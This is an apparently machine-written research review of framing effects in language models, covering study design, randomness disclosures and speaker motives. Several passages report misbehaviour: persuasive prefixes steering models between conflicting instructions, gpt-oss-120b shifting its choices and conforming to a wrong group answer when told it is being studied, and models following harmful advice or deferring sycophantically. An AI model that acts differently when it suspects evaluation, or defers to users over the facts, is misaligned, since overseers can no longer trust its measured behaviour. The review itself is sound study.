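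Human raters gave pairs of the versions an average of only 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, so some may have differed slightly in meaning. But such differences don't easily explain why people agreed so much more than models did. At a moderate randomness setting, even an identical prompt scored only 0.39 across runs, about the same as different prompts at the minimum setting. Running each wording once at the moderate setting would therefore show very little about whether the wording matters.

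### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of no effect

The 1-point gap in the invented example does not show that the frame has no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers must choose an equivalence margin, which is the range of effects they would consider too small to matter, and they should choose it before seeing the data. They can then claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the margin.

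The 90% interval in the example runs from about −3.4 to 5.4 points. If the experimenter had chosen a margin of 3 points in either direction, the result would be inconclusive.

Demonstrating equivalence often takes a lot of data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a planning formula for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing how often a model says yes under two frames:

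$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, p_d}{m^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, $p_d$ is the proportion of items on which the two frames get different answers, and $m$ is the margin. The constants give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true difference is zero. Suppose the frames disagree on 7% of items, which is about the noise level that Zhang and colleagues measured. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 174 items, and a margin of 2 points requires 1,082. If the frame shifts the answers by 1 point, the 2-point margin requires about four times as many items.

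Some researchers instead wait until they have their data, then calculate the smallest margin it would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures but treats them only as bounds on how large the effect could be, and counts a wide bound as inconclusive. Chandramouli and Gernand, who let models open information cards before choosing, similarly use separate labels for "within threshold" and "inconclusive" gaps.

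### What counterbalancing can and cannot do

Repeating a prompt doesn't help if something else changes along with the frame. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, described an imaginary vote to 82 models in two ways and ran each version 20 times. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough other people choose B too. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs when the description focused on the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

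Sampling noise can't produce a gap that large. A fixed preference for the letter A wouldn't explain it either, because it would affect both versions equally. But A was always the safe option, each frame had only one wording, and the prompt's layout changed with the frame, so a preference for A that depends on layout could contribute. The cooperative version also never states outright that people who choose A survive if A wins, so the two versions are equivalent only if the reader infers this.

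Counterbalancing addresses the problems with labels and layout. The experimenter presents every frame, option order and answer label equally often, so that none always appears with the same content. With two of each, covering every combination takes eight versions of each question.

Examining each combination of frame and option order before averaging can reveal differences that the average hides. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. In the gain frame, Jev chose certainty in all 500 runs. In the loss frame, it chose certainty in all 250 runs that listed the certain option first, but took the risk in 15 of the 250 that listed the risky option first. The average framing effect of 3 percentage points therefore combined a 6-point effect in one order with no effect in the other. In an edited version of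 the task, all 1,000 answers favored certainty, so the choices alone showed no framing effect, but the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option was about 11 points lower in the loss frame.

Counterbalancing removes a framing effect from an average without explaining it, which is its main limit. To find out whether a model generally prefers safe options, a researcher can use gain frames for half of the prompts and loss frames for the other half, so that neither frame dominates the result. But a user normally sees only one frame, and the advice they get still depends on it. Counterbalancing also can't show whether the model inferred intent from the wording or reacted to the word "not", since either could produce the same effect in every order and with every label.

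### Length and position as rival explanations

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) has careful controls but leaves the question of intent open. The researchers gave models two conflicting instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity. Without further guidance, the models attempted both in 75% to 97% of cases. The researchers then put a short phrase before one of the instructions, such as "In crisis mode - need help right now with:". They wrote 400 of these prefixes, covering 13 influence strategies, and tested them with 50 pairs of instructions on five open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public).

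When the prefix came before the first instruction, models often still attempted both instructions, and the effects of different prefixes were hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore always put it before the second instruction, and they ran each pair in both orders so that neither task had an advantage. To control for length, they also tested nonsense text ("lorem ipsum") about as long as the prefix in the same place. The nonsense text had some effect too, with the Qwen models following only the second instruction in 42% of those cases. But real prefixes raised the rate of following only the marked instruction by 43% to 233% relative to the nonsense text, depending on the model.

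The strategies also ranked similarly across the five models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.84, where 1 means they are identical. Appeals to reciprocity, claims of authority and direct commands worked best, while hypotheticals and appeals to what other AI systems do worked worst.

These controls make length and position poor explanations for the result, but they don't rule out intent inference. Someone who writes "Make this the sole focus right now" before one of two conflicting instructions has more or less said which one to follow, whereas someone who writes "In a theoretical framework, how would you approach" seems much less eager. A model that correctly infers what the requester wants would therefore produce much of this ranking. Intent inference explains reciprocity's high rank less clearly, since "I've been patient and understanding with you" reveals little about which task matters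 more, but that prefix goes on to ask for help "now", which could be a clue. Geng and colleagues say that this susceptibility is not necessarily a flaw.

### Questions with one correct answer

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking questions whose correct answers don't depend on what the requester wants, such as which of two people spent more money. If a frame pushes a model toward wrong answers to these questions, it is causing mistakes, whatever the mechanism.

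Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, built 300 problems of this kind. Each one describes two people's spending, time or other quantities, and the model has to say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first person's. The researchers wrote 14 versions of the prompt. Some are neutral, and others include a cue word in a question ("Did Person A spend more...") or in a remark ("Person A often spends more..."). For each possible answer $y$, they calculated

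$$\text{DirErr}(y) = \frac{\text{number of times the model wrongly answered } y}{\text{number of problems where } y \text{ was wrong}}$$

The experiment, run in May 2025, covered six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Even with a neutral prompt, the models strongly tended to answer "more", with error rates from 26% to 93%, so a neutral baseline is essential. Cue words generally pushed errors toward the word in the prompt. This effect was clearest for "equal", which models rarely gave by mistake under neutral wording but wrongly gave in up to 94% of possible cases with an "equal" cue. Letting the models reason freely before answering brought most error rates below 30%, though the cues still had some influence.

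Some of these errors may come from confusion about the direction of the comparison. Shafiei and colleagues found that when models had to give their reasoning and answer in a fixed format, they often calculated correctly but then answered in the terms of the cue. For instance, a model might report that Person A spends less than Person B when the expected answer was that Person B spends more.

The direction of the comparison might also explain an odd result for Claude Sonnet 3.7. An opening remark with the word "less" raised its errors toward "more" from 26% to 51%. A remark that Person A often spends less implies that Person B spends more, so the model may have been responding to that meaning. If so, following the remark instead of the actual numbers was still a mistake, but the word "less" alone didn't cause it.

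*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to more realistic problems. Its benchmark has 54,756 questions about 756 cases, and experts decided the correct answers. A question can name the right answer ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). Yes-or-no questions also come in a negated form ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), which reverses the correct reply, so a model can't do well by always agreeing.

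On multiple-choice questions, the nine models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording and 70% to 90% of the time when the wording favored the correct answer. When the wording favored a wrong answer, accuracy was 48% to 62%, and seven of the nine models did worse than with neutral wording.

In the paper, no model got every yes-or-no question right for a single case. Even an accurate model would rarely do so, because each case has more than 54 of these questions. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right for about 0.3% of cases. The models' average accuracy of 52% to 61% on these questions is more worrying, because always answering yes would score 50%. With accuracy this low, it is hard to separate the effect of the frame from trouble with negation or from not knowing the answer.

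In the multiple-choice results, accuracy also depended on where the misleading part of the prompt was. Mistral 7B was right 85% of the time when a misleading premise came with a neutral question, but only 28% when the question itself named a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%. A misleading premise seems to be at least as good a clue to what the user believes as a question that names a wrong answer, so Mistral's result looks more like a reaction to the form of the question than an inference about the user.

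Still, some wrong answers could come from intent inference, if the model guessed what the requester believed and answered to match.

### Reasoning models and current models

Kim and colleagues allowed only short, direct answers and tested no closed models, so their results may not apply to models that reason first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning models with conversational ones. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between risky options and ran each prompt 10 times per model. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose the option with the better average payoff, and changing the order of the options or switching between gains and losses made little difference to this. Conversational models were sensitive to both changes, and more sensitive than people to the switch between gains and losses. Comparisons between related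 open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning largely explains the difference between the two types.

But the gain and loss versions here describe different outcomes, whereas the two frames in the disease problem describe the same ones. One choice is between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. In the loss version, the chooser loses those amounts instead. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about averages should take it in the gain version and avoid it in the loss version. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its choice reverses in this way. A cautious person who picked the certain option both times would count as inconsistent, even though that isn't irrational. The study is good evidence that reasoning models can maximize average payoffs, but weak evidence that their choices stay the same across equivalent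 wordings.

The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that wording still affects stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation between equivalent frames in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4%. The rate was about 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 63% for the older GPT-4o-mini. All of these rates are well above the noise level, but the exact ranking isn't reliable, because in the smaller follow-up Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 14% and Claude's was 32%. Parikh's results for GPT-5.6-Luna suggest that wording also matters in the stronger models released since then.

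A likely reason for the contrast is that a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble, whereas no calculation settles whether someone should put their savings into a friend's startup. Zhang and colleagues also told models to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them, but this lowered the rate of changed recommendations only from 34.2% to 22.8%. If the models had simply failed to notice that the two wordings were equivalent, the instruction should probably have helped more.

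## Telling the reader that the wording was chosen at random

Careful repetition can establish that a framing effect exists, but it can't show whether the model inferred something about the requester. Telling the model that the wording was chosen at random can help answer that question, because words picked by a coin flip are no evidence that the requester is worried.

### Building the test

The design crosses the two frames with three accounts of who chose between them: the requester, chance, or nobody in particular, because the prompt doesn't say. For the question about the friend's startup, the experimenter could add one of these sentences:

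| Account | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Requester | The user personally chose which of two equivalent phrasings of the odds to send. |
| Chance | The app randomly chose which of two equivalent phrasings of the odds to send. |
| Nothing said | The app normally stores which of a user's recent messages it has already sent. |

Each sentence has 14 words. The irrelevant sentence is included because almost any addition to a prompt can change a model's answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. The requester and chance sentences differ in only two words. Both include the information that another phrasing existed, so that information can't explain a difference between their effects.

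The "nothing said" condition shows what the model assumes by default. If the framing effect there matches the effect when the model is told that the requester chose the wording, the model probably takes ordinary prompts to reflect what the requester wanted to say. If it is closer to the effect when the model is told that the wording was chosen at random, the model may be treating a bare decision problem as a test question. This comparison is less controlled, though, because only the other two conditions mention an equivalent phrasing, which could prompt the model to check its answer for consistency.

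Another useful control comes from *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests how models respond when someone suggests a wrong answer to a question in an African language. One of its follow-up prompts presents the wrong answer as correct, while another names the same answer but tells the model not to rely on it. A framing experiment could similarly quote the gloomy phrase in the prompt and tell the model to disregard it. Any shift toward caution would then suggest that the phrase can affect the answer even when nobody is using it to describe the investment.

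The experimenter also needs a comprehension check on the sentence saying that the wording was chosen at random. With people, the check has to come after the judgment so that it doesn't influence their answer. With a model, the experimenter can run the same prompt again with a different final question, such as who picked the wording. A wrong answer shows that the model didn't register the sentence. Since the model could answer correctly just by repeating what it read, it also helps to ask how likely it is that the app really chose at random.

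Comparing two framing effects may not take far more data than measuring one. In the earlier invented example with five paraphrases and 50 runs of each, the standard error of a single framing effect was 2.4 points, mostly because of differences between paraphrases. Suppose the experimenter uses the same paraphrases under every account of how the wording was chosen, and each paraphrase shifts the answers by the same amount under each account. Those shifts then cancel out of $D$, the difference between the framing effects under the requester's choice and under chance. Only sampling noise remains, and the standard error of $D$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 100 / 250}$, or about 1.3 points.

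### People who learned that a computer picked the words

The clearest human test of the disclosure did not produce the result that the simple Bayesian account predicts. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, gave 439 undergraduates the basketball scenario, in which a player either "made 40%" of his shots or "missed 60%". Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the phrasing, and half that a computer had chosen it at random. The students then rated the player's value to the team from 1 to 10.

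Participants rated the player more highly after "made" under both accounts, and the framing effect did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.50).

The disclosure may still have had an effect. A rough calculation from Leong's test statistics gives a 95% confidence interval for $D$ that extends about 0.8 times the average framing effect on either side of the estimate. The data are compatible with a 40% reduction in the effect, but not with its complete disappearance, which would require $D$ to be twice the average effect. The procedure also went straight from the rating to demographic questions, without checking whether participants had noticed or believed the statement about the computer.

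Leong then tried a less artificial way of making the wording uninformative. In Study 2a, 436 participants imagined that a friend had picked up a package of ground beef with a partly torn label and described it as "85% lean" or "15% fat". The tear either left both descriptions readable or removed one, in which case the friend used the other. A friend who can only read "85% lean" reveals little by saying it, so the framing effect should have been smaller when one description was missing, but it wasn't significantly different.

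Study 2b, with 381 participants, also included the opposite case. The label showed only "15% fat", for instance, but the friend still said "85% lean". Someone who converts the figure presumably has a reason, so the framing effect should have been larger than when the friend read out what was there. Again there was no significant difference. Both studies relied on participants noticing in a picture which half of the label was missing and connecting this with what the friend said. Each participant saw only one version, so some may never have thought about the tear.

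Even if the participants understood that the wording was chosen at random, they may have been unable to use that knowledge. Leong suggests that the inference from a frame is fast and mostly unconscious, so people can't combine it with what they explicitly know about how the words were chosen. The idea goes back to an analogy from Sher and McKenzie, in which Bob knows that a nervous disorder causes the slight upward curl at the corners of Sue's mouth but may still get the impression that she is happy.

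This explanation is plausible, but these results can't distinguish it from the traditional one. If "made" simply sounds better than "missed", the framing effect should also persist when readers are told that a computer chose the wording. The case for automatic inference depends on other evidence, including a game, covered in the next section, in which listeners stopped responding to frames once speakers had a reason to mislead them.

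People can make inferences from wording and still respond to it just as strongly after being told it was chosen at random. $D$ measures only the part of the inference that readers revise when they learn how the words were chosen. Subtracting the effect under random wording therefore gives a fair estimate of total inference for an ideal Bayesian reader, but probably an underestimate for a human reader.

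### When the source of a description does matter

People sometimes adjust when they are told that what they are reading was selected at random. *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987) adapted a problem by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants learned that a group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They then read about one member, Hans K., a careful and conservative man who enjoys sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, people paid little attention to the 30% base rate and judged mainly by the description.

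Schwarz and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because people expect a speaker to say relevant things, and so assume that a psychologist who describes Hans K. wants them to use the description. To test this, the researchers told some participants that a psychologist had written the description and others that a computer had drawn the sentences at random from the psychologists' file. The average estimate was 76% in the first group and 40% in the second. Both groups read the same sentences, so pleasant or unpleasant words can't explain the difference.

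The researchers also ran a version that presented the task as a statistics problem, with an unspecified "researcher" in place of the psychologist. The estimates tended to go the other way, at 55% for the researcher's description and 74% for the computer's, although this difference was not significant on its own. They attribute this to people regarding a random sample as representative, and therefore *more* trustworthy, when they are thinking about statistics. A disclosure therefore has to say exactly what chance decided, because readers could take "randomly selected" as a sign of quality. "A coin flip decided which of two equivalent sentences to use" is harder to misread.

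This experiment had only 44 participants, or 11 per condition. The layout also changed with the story. The psychologist's description was a typed paragraph, while the computer's was a printout with a number beside each sentence. No participant expressed doubts about the story afterward.

The results may differ from those of the basketball study because the computer there chose at random between two ways of stating one fact, while the computer in the Hans K. study chose at random which facts participants would see. Deciding whether facts are relevant is a fairly deliberate judgment, and people may find it easier to revise than a quick impression from the word "missed". If language models resemble people in this respect, evidence that they discount randomly chosen information won't show that they also discount randomly chosen wording.

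### What models do with news about randomness

Most of the evidence on language models concerns information rather than equivalent frames. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked models factual questions after showing them a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low. The prompt attributed the number to either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. The study scored each model's reaction on an index that is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the number does.

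With the random number, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, which means it more or less adopted a number that was described in the prompt as unrelated to the question. The larger open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. But a model that can already answer the question correctly doesn't need either number, so a low score may reflect factual knowledge rather than attention to the source.

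Jhang also tested everyday decisions in which one option carried a label such as "default". The prompt said the label was randomly assigned, and several models barely reacted to it. They reacted much more to a recommendation from an adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances, which is roughly what a sensible reader would do. But the experiment had no version in which somebody had deliberately chosen the default, so it can't show whether the disclosure caused the small effect or the models would have ignored the label anyway.

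*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested the effect of disclosing a motive rather than a random choice. Models chose between software tools, one of which had a description optimized to attract them. They were less likely to choose that tool when it was labeled as sponsored or when they were otherwise warned, but it still had an advantage. Models can therefore make some allowance for where a description came from, though the study doesn't show whether they would do the same if told that a phrase was chosen at random from equivalent ones.

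#### Simulated customers

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show what can happen when a model doesn't know that an experimenter has set something at random. To learn how price affects purchases when everything else stays the same, they asked GPT-4o-mini to play a grocery store customer and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price.

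The model changed other details of the store along with the product's price. When Gui and Toubia asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price for the product led it to report a higher price for a competing brand, a higher price on the last shopping trip and a later expiration date. These are reasonable guesses about a real store, where an expensive carton of juice may mean an expensive neighborhood, but they distort an experiment on price. As the price rose, the model's simulated purchases first increased and then fell, whereas purchases in a survey of about 1,000 people fell, as they usually do.

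Gui and Toubia explain this as a confusion between what customers do when the price *happens to be* $8 and what they do when somebody *sets* it to $8. In causal inference notation, these are $P(Y \mid D)$ and $P(Y \mid do(D))$, where $D$ is the price and $Y$ is the purchase. A high price is evidence about the store unless an experimenter drew it at random. Likewise, the words "40% chance of not turning out well" are evidence about the requester if the requester chose them, but not if a coin flip selected them.

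Telling GPT-4o-mini that the price was randomly drawn from a stated range reduced the average gap between its predicted probability of a purchase and the actual one by about a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397. Across a series of GPT models, including ones that reason before answering, the improvement ranged from 1% to over 60%.

The new prompt changed the model's role as well as disclosing that the prices were random, so the result may not mean that the models understood the disclosure and stopped making the unwanted inferences. The original prompt began by telling the model that it was a customer, while the new one called it "an expert in predicting customer behavior". The expert role might produce better predictions than the customer role even without the disclosure. Testing a prompt with the expert role and no disclosure would have separated the effects of the two changes.

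The study also measured how well the models predicted people's choices, not how they made their own. The prompt that disclosed the random pricing said that the customer didn't know about it. A model could use the disclosure to forecast better and still be swayed by random wording when giving its own advice. Two prices, unlike two frames, are also different facts, so a customer should respond to them differently. The results support the general idea that models fill in unstated details from whatever the prompt varies, and they give some reason to hope that disclosure helps.

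Another way to block an inference is to state the missing fact in the prompt, but this can give that fact too much emphasis. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing soft drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, which made them far more calculating than real shoppers. In a framing experiment, telling the model that "the user is not worried about this investment" might similarly make worry the main topic. Disclosing that the wording was chosen at random at least avoids suggesting a particular attitude.

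### The disclosure also reveals an experiment

People who ask for advice don't normally say that their wording was chosen at random, but experimenters do. The disclosure may therefore reveal to the model that it is in a study, and perhaps even what the study is about. This is the most serious confound in the design, because a model's training data probably include many descriptions of framing experiments and their results.

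Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how much this could matter. The study gave gpt-oss-120b a risky-choice problem in gain and loss wording, either as a routine task or with a statement in the system prompt naming the psychological effect under test. It used both the textbook disease problem and an invented scenario about failures in a delivery network. The framing effect was the difference in how often the model chose the safe option:

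| Scenario | Routine task | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model chose the safe option nearly every time with both the gain and loss wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option in 99% of runs with the gain wording of the disease problem, but in only 38% with the loss wording. That is a gap of 61 points, compared with about 50 points for people.

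The effect was larger for the invented problem than for the famous one, which suggests that the model was not just reciting the famous result. It may have learned the general pattern of framing experiments and reproduced it, or it may behave differently whenever a prompt looks like an evaluation. Bose points out that one way to find out is to mislabel the experiment, for example by telling the model that a framing problem is a study of some other bias, but the paper does not include this test.

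The study's version of Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant speaks, produced a similar result. When the prompt didn't mention the experiment, gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of cases on the textbook task, sometimes stating the correct answer and then giving the group's answer instead. Naming the experiment did not have this effect on two Llama models, which almost never conformed under either prompt.

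The framing result covers one model and one pair of scenarios, and it doesn't show that framing effects in models are always an act. Chandramouli and Gernand found large effects in six models without naming the experiment. Even when those models could open cards with more information about the problem, 10 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit showed a clear effect. But models may recognize the disease problem without a label. Lin lists this as a general threat to psychological tests of language models, since a model that has seen a test item in training may respond to what it learned about the item instead of the item's content.

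A coin-flip disclosure is a weaker hint than the name of the experiment, and Bose did not test whether such indirect hints are enough. If they are, they could distort $D$ in either direction. Suppose a model's inference about the requester accounts for 8 points and the model has no bias toward particular words. The disclosure removes the inference but also makes the model act out a framing effect of 6 points. $D$ is then 8 − 6 = 2, and the experimenter concludes that the model inferred hardly anything. In the opposite direction, a model that recognizes a framing experiment might suppress its word bias completely, much like the recruiter who corrected for the sound of "made". The experimenter would then mistake all of that bias for inference.

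One remedy is to reveal the experiment in every condition. The prompt could say "In this study, the user picked the phrasing" in one condition and "In this study, a coin flip picked the phrasing" in the other, which would make any reaction to being studied more similar across the two. But a model told it is in a study may doubt that the user exists. A further control could mention a study of decision-making without saying who chose the words.

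It may be better to give the randomness an ordinary explanation, as the torn label did. For example, an investment app might have two versions of a form, one asking for the chance of success and the other for the chance of failure. Users have no choice about which version loads, and the prompt can include this fact without sounding like a psychology experiment. In the matching control, the form would let users pick which figure to enter.

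### What a remaining effect could mean

If an experimenter has done all this and the model's advice still depends on the wording after the disclosure, there are at least four possible causes, and several may operate at once.

The simplest explanation for the remaining effect is disbelief. The model can't verify the disclosure, which is just another sentence in the prompt. Like the recruiter who was only 80% sure of the coin flip, a model with some doubt has reason to keep part of its original inference. The experimenter can ask the model how likely it is that a coin flip chose the wording, then compare the answer with the size of the remaining effect. If the model reports near-certainty and the effect hasn't shrunk at all, disbelief is a poor explanation, assuming the report is accurate.

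The model may instead believe the disclosure but fail to use it, as Leong suspects of people. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a similar failure when models were supposed to set information aside. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the race and gender of the person concerned. They compared each model's answers with those it gave when the prompt left these details out.

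The researchers measured answers by the log-odds of "yes" over "no". Mentioning race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 units on average. Telling it to ignore these details increased the shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions reduced some of the systematic differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave when the details were left out. Qwen showed the same pattern. So an instruction about how to treat information can change a model's answers a lot without producing the intended ones. Telling a model that the wording was chosen at random calls for a similar adjustment, although it gives the model a reason to discount the wording instead of ordering it to ignore something.

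To help test for this, experimenters could tell the model, in different versions of the prompt, that the app picks the phrasing at random for 10%, 50% or 90% of users. If users who choose for themselves pick the two frames equally often, a model that uses this information correctly should keep 90%, 50% and 10% of its original inference, respectively. A framing effect that declines steadily as the percentage rises would be hard to explain as a reaction to the word "random", because every version contains it. If the effect doesn't change, the model either isn't using the information or wasn't making an inference to begin with.

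The effect would also survive the disclosure if it came from word association. A model may have learned that phrases such as "not turning out well" tend to come before cautious advice, and reproduce that pattern regardless of who chose the phrase. This is hard to distinguish from an inference that the model makes automatically and can't revise, because the disclosure would change neither. The control that quotes the phrase and tells the model to disregard it gives some evidence about which explanation is right. If the quoted phrase changes the advice as much as the ordinary frame does, association is more likely, because the quoted phrase no longer expresses anyone's view of the investment.

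Finally, the wording may change the model's goal. For example, reading about failure may lead it to put more weight on protecting savings. As the earlier startup example showed, we can't distinguish this from a habit of reacting to negative words by looking at the model's advice on a single question. But a changed goal should also affect its other decisions under the same wording, such as which risks it investigates or how much it would give up to keep the savings safe.

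## Changing who speaks, what they want and who will see the answer

Experimenters can also test for inference by varying what the speaker knows and wants. Such differences are far more common in requests for advice than mentions of a coin flip. If a frame affects the answer because of what it reveals about the speaker, the effect should shrink when the speaker is uninformed or has a reason to mislead, and grow when the speaker is reliable. If the model is biased toward the word itself, the effect should stay about the same whoever says it.

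In the recruiter example, a knowledgeable, honest scout's choice between "made 40%" and "missed 60%" produced a rational framing effect of 1.2 points. Suppose the report instead comes from an agent who wants the team to sign the player, and who writes "made" for 90% of good players and 80% of poor ones. The recruiter should then value the player at 5.59 points after "made" and 5.00 after "missed", a framing effect of only 0.59. Before any report, the player is worth 5.5 points, so "made" adds just 0.09, while "missed" takes off 0.5 because it is a surprising admission from an agent. If the report comes from a clerk who knows nothing about the league, the rational effect is zero because the choice of word can't depend on whether the player is good.

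*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* uses the term "rhetorical sampling" for evidence that a speaker selects to persuade. To test whether a model accounts for this selection, an experimenter has to compare framing effects across speakers, not just average answers. A model that trusts an accountant more than a salesman may give more favorable advice under both frames when the accountant is speaking, but that difference is not evidence about framing. As in the coin-flip test, the comparison can mislead if distrust of the speaker also makes the reader correct for a bias.

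### Rivals and torn labels

People adjust to a speaker's motives more readily than to a speaker's lack of choice. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants, using equivalent descriptions such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. The experiments made these frames less informative by either limiting the speaker's choice between them or making the speaker and listener competitors. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect, whether participants saw several versions or only one. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced it only occasionally, mostly when participants saw several versions.

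This fits Leong's findings. The framing effect in those studies persisted when a computer made a random choice and when a label was torn, but it disappeared in a competitive game. In the game, 146 undergraduates played in pairs. The speaker saw two cups of water, a target and a hidden one, and sent a message that described how full or how empty the target was. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. For 16 rounds, both players scored a point when the guess was right. For the next 16, the speaker scored only when the guess was wrong.

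When speakers and listeners had aligned interests, listeners followed the frame in 71% of rounds, guessing "fuller" after a "full" message and "emptier" after an "empty" one. When their interests were opposed, listeners did so in 51% of rounds, about what random guessing would produce. Speakers chose the frame that fit the comparison between the cups in 75% of cooperative rounds and 49% of competitive ones.

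Listeners may have noticed from feedback that the messages had stopped being useful, rather than working it out from the speaker's motives, because every pair played the cooperative rounds first and saw the correct answer after each round. Some of the original 71% may also have come from matching "full" with "fuller". Leong ran the cooperative game again with 49 new pairs and reversed the question, so that listeners said whether the *hidden* cup was fuller or emptier. Pairs were then as likely to settle on the opposite code as on the expected one, at 40% each. Word matching can apparently disappear under competition too, so the change doesn't prove that listeners had been making the inference that information leakage predicts.

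Defaults show a similar pattern. Whoever sets an option as the default may be implicitly recommending it. Leong describes a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which people accepted the default 90% of the time when their interests matched those of the person who set it, and 58% of the time when their interests conflicted.

Motives work better than torn labels as a manipulation in experiments with people, perhaps because people have plenty of practice with rivals and salespeople and very little with torn labels. Language models have read a great deal about both, so it isn't clear that motives would work better with them too.

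### Whether models consider a speaker's motives

Models can take a speaker's motives into account when the prompt makes them obvious. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. The models then saw a number from another player and could revise their estimates. They moved further toward the number when it was the player's own answer, secretly observed, than when it was deliberate advice. They also moved further when the two players' payoffs were cooperative than when they were competitive. Differences in the quality of the numbers could explain part of this, because another copy of the same model generated the advice and a competitor has reason to give bad advice.

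Their second experiment had a more exact standard of comparison, which came from *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* by Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024). In that model, a speaker who recommends action $a$ cares about a mixture of the listener's reward $R_L$ and the speaker's own reward $R_S$:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1 - \lambda) R_S(a)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker favors recommendations likely to produce a high joint reward, and the listener interprets a recommendation by applying Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker. The same recommendation is therefore much better evidence from a friend with nothing to gain than from a stranger on a $1,000 commission.

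Wu and colleagues described 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from recommending a product. They asked each language model how much it trusted each speaker, how attractive each payment was, and how good the product seemed. They then calculated what a rational listener with the same trust and incentive ratings would conclude. The correlation between this prediction and the models' actual judgments was 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models that don't reason before answering, and 0.33 to 0.72 for three reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the listener but −0.14 when it was advising a user, which is the role that matters for an assistant.

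The correlations for three of the models fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 on real advertisements, which were 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The models did better on short transcripts than on long ones, so the extra material may have distracted them. The earlier experiment also put all 16 speakers in one conversation, where the differences between them were easy to see.

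These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones also have trouble acting on what they can tell about an adviser. In tasks by Robinson and colleagues, models followed harmful advice even though they rated it as harmful when asked. The prompt called the advice a "suggestion" from an external adviser and did not reveal the adviser's aim. The researchers then added a program that used the model's own ratings to update an estimate of how useful the adviser was, and weighed this against the model's ability to do the task alone. This mostly restored performance under malicious advice while keeping much of the benefit of good advice.

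If a framing effect stays the same when the speaker changes from a friend to a salesman, the model may have missed the salesman's motive, or detected it but not used it. An experimenter should state the motive plainly, keep the prompt short, and separately ask the model how trustworthy each speaker is.

### The user as one source among others

So far the speaker has been a third person, but in most requests it is the user. Researchers usually call a model's excessive deference to a user's views sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of this deference, at least on factual questions, is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to any claim in the prompt.

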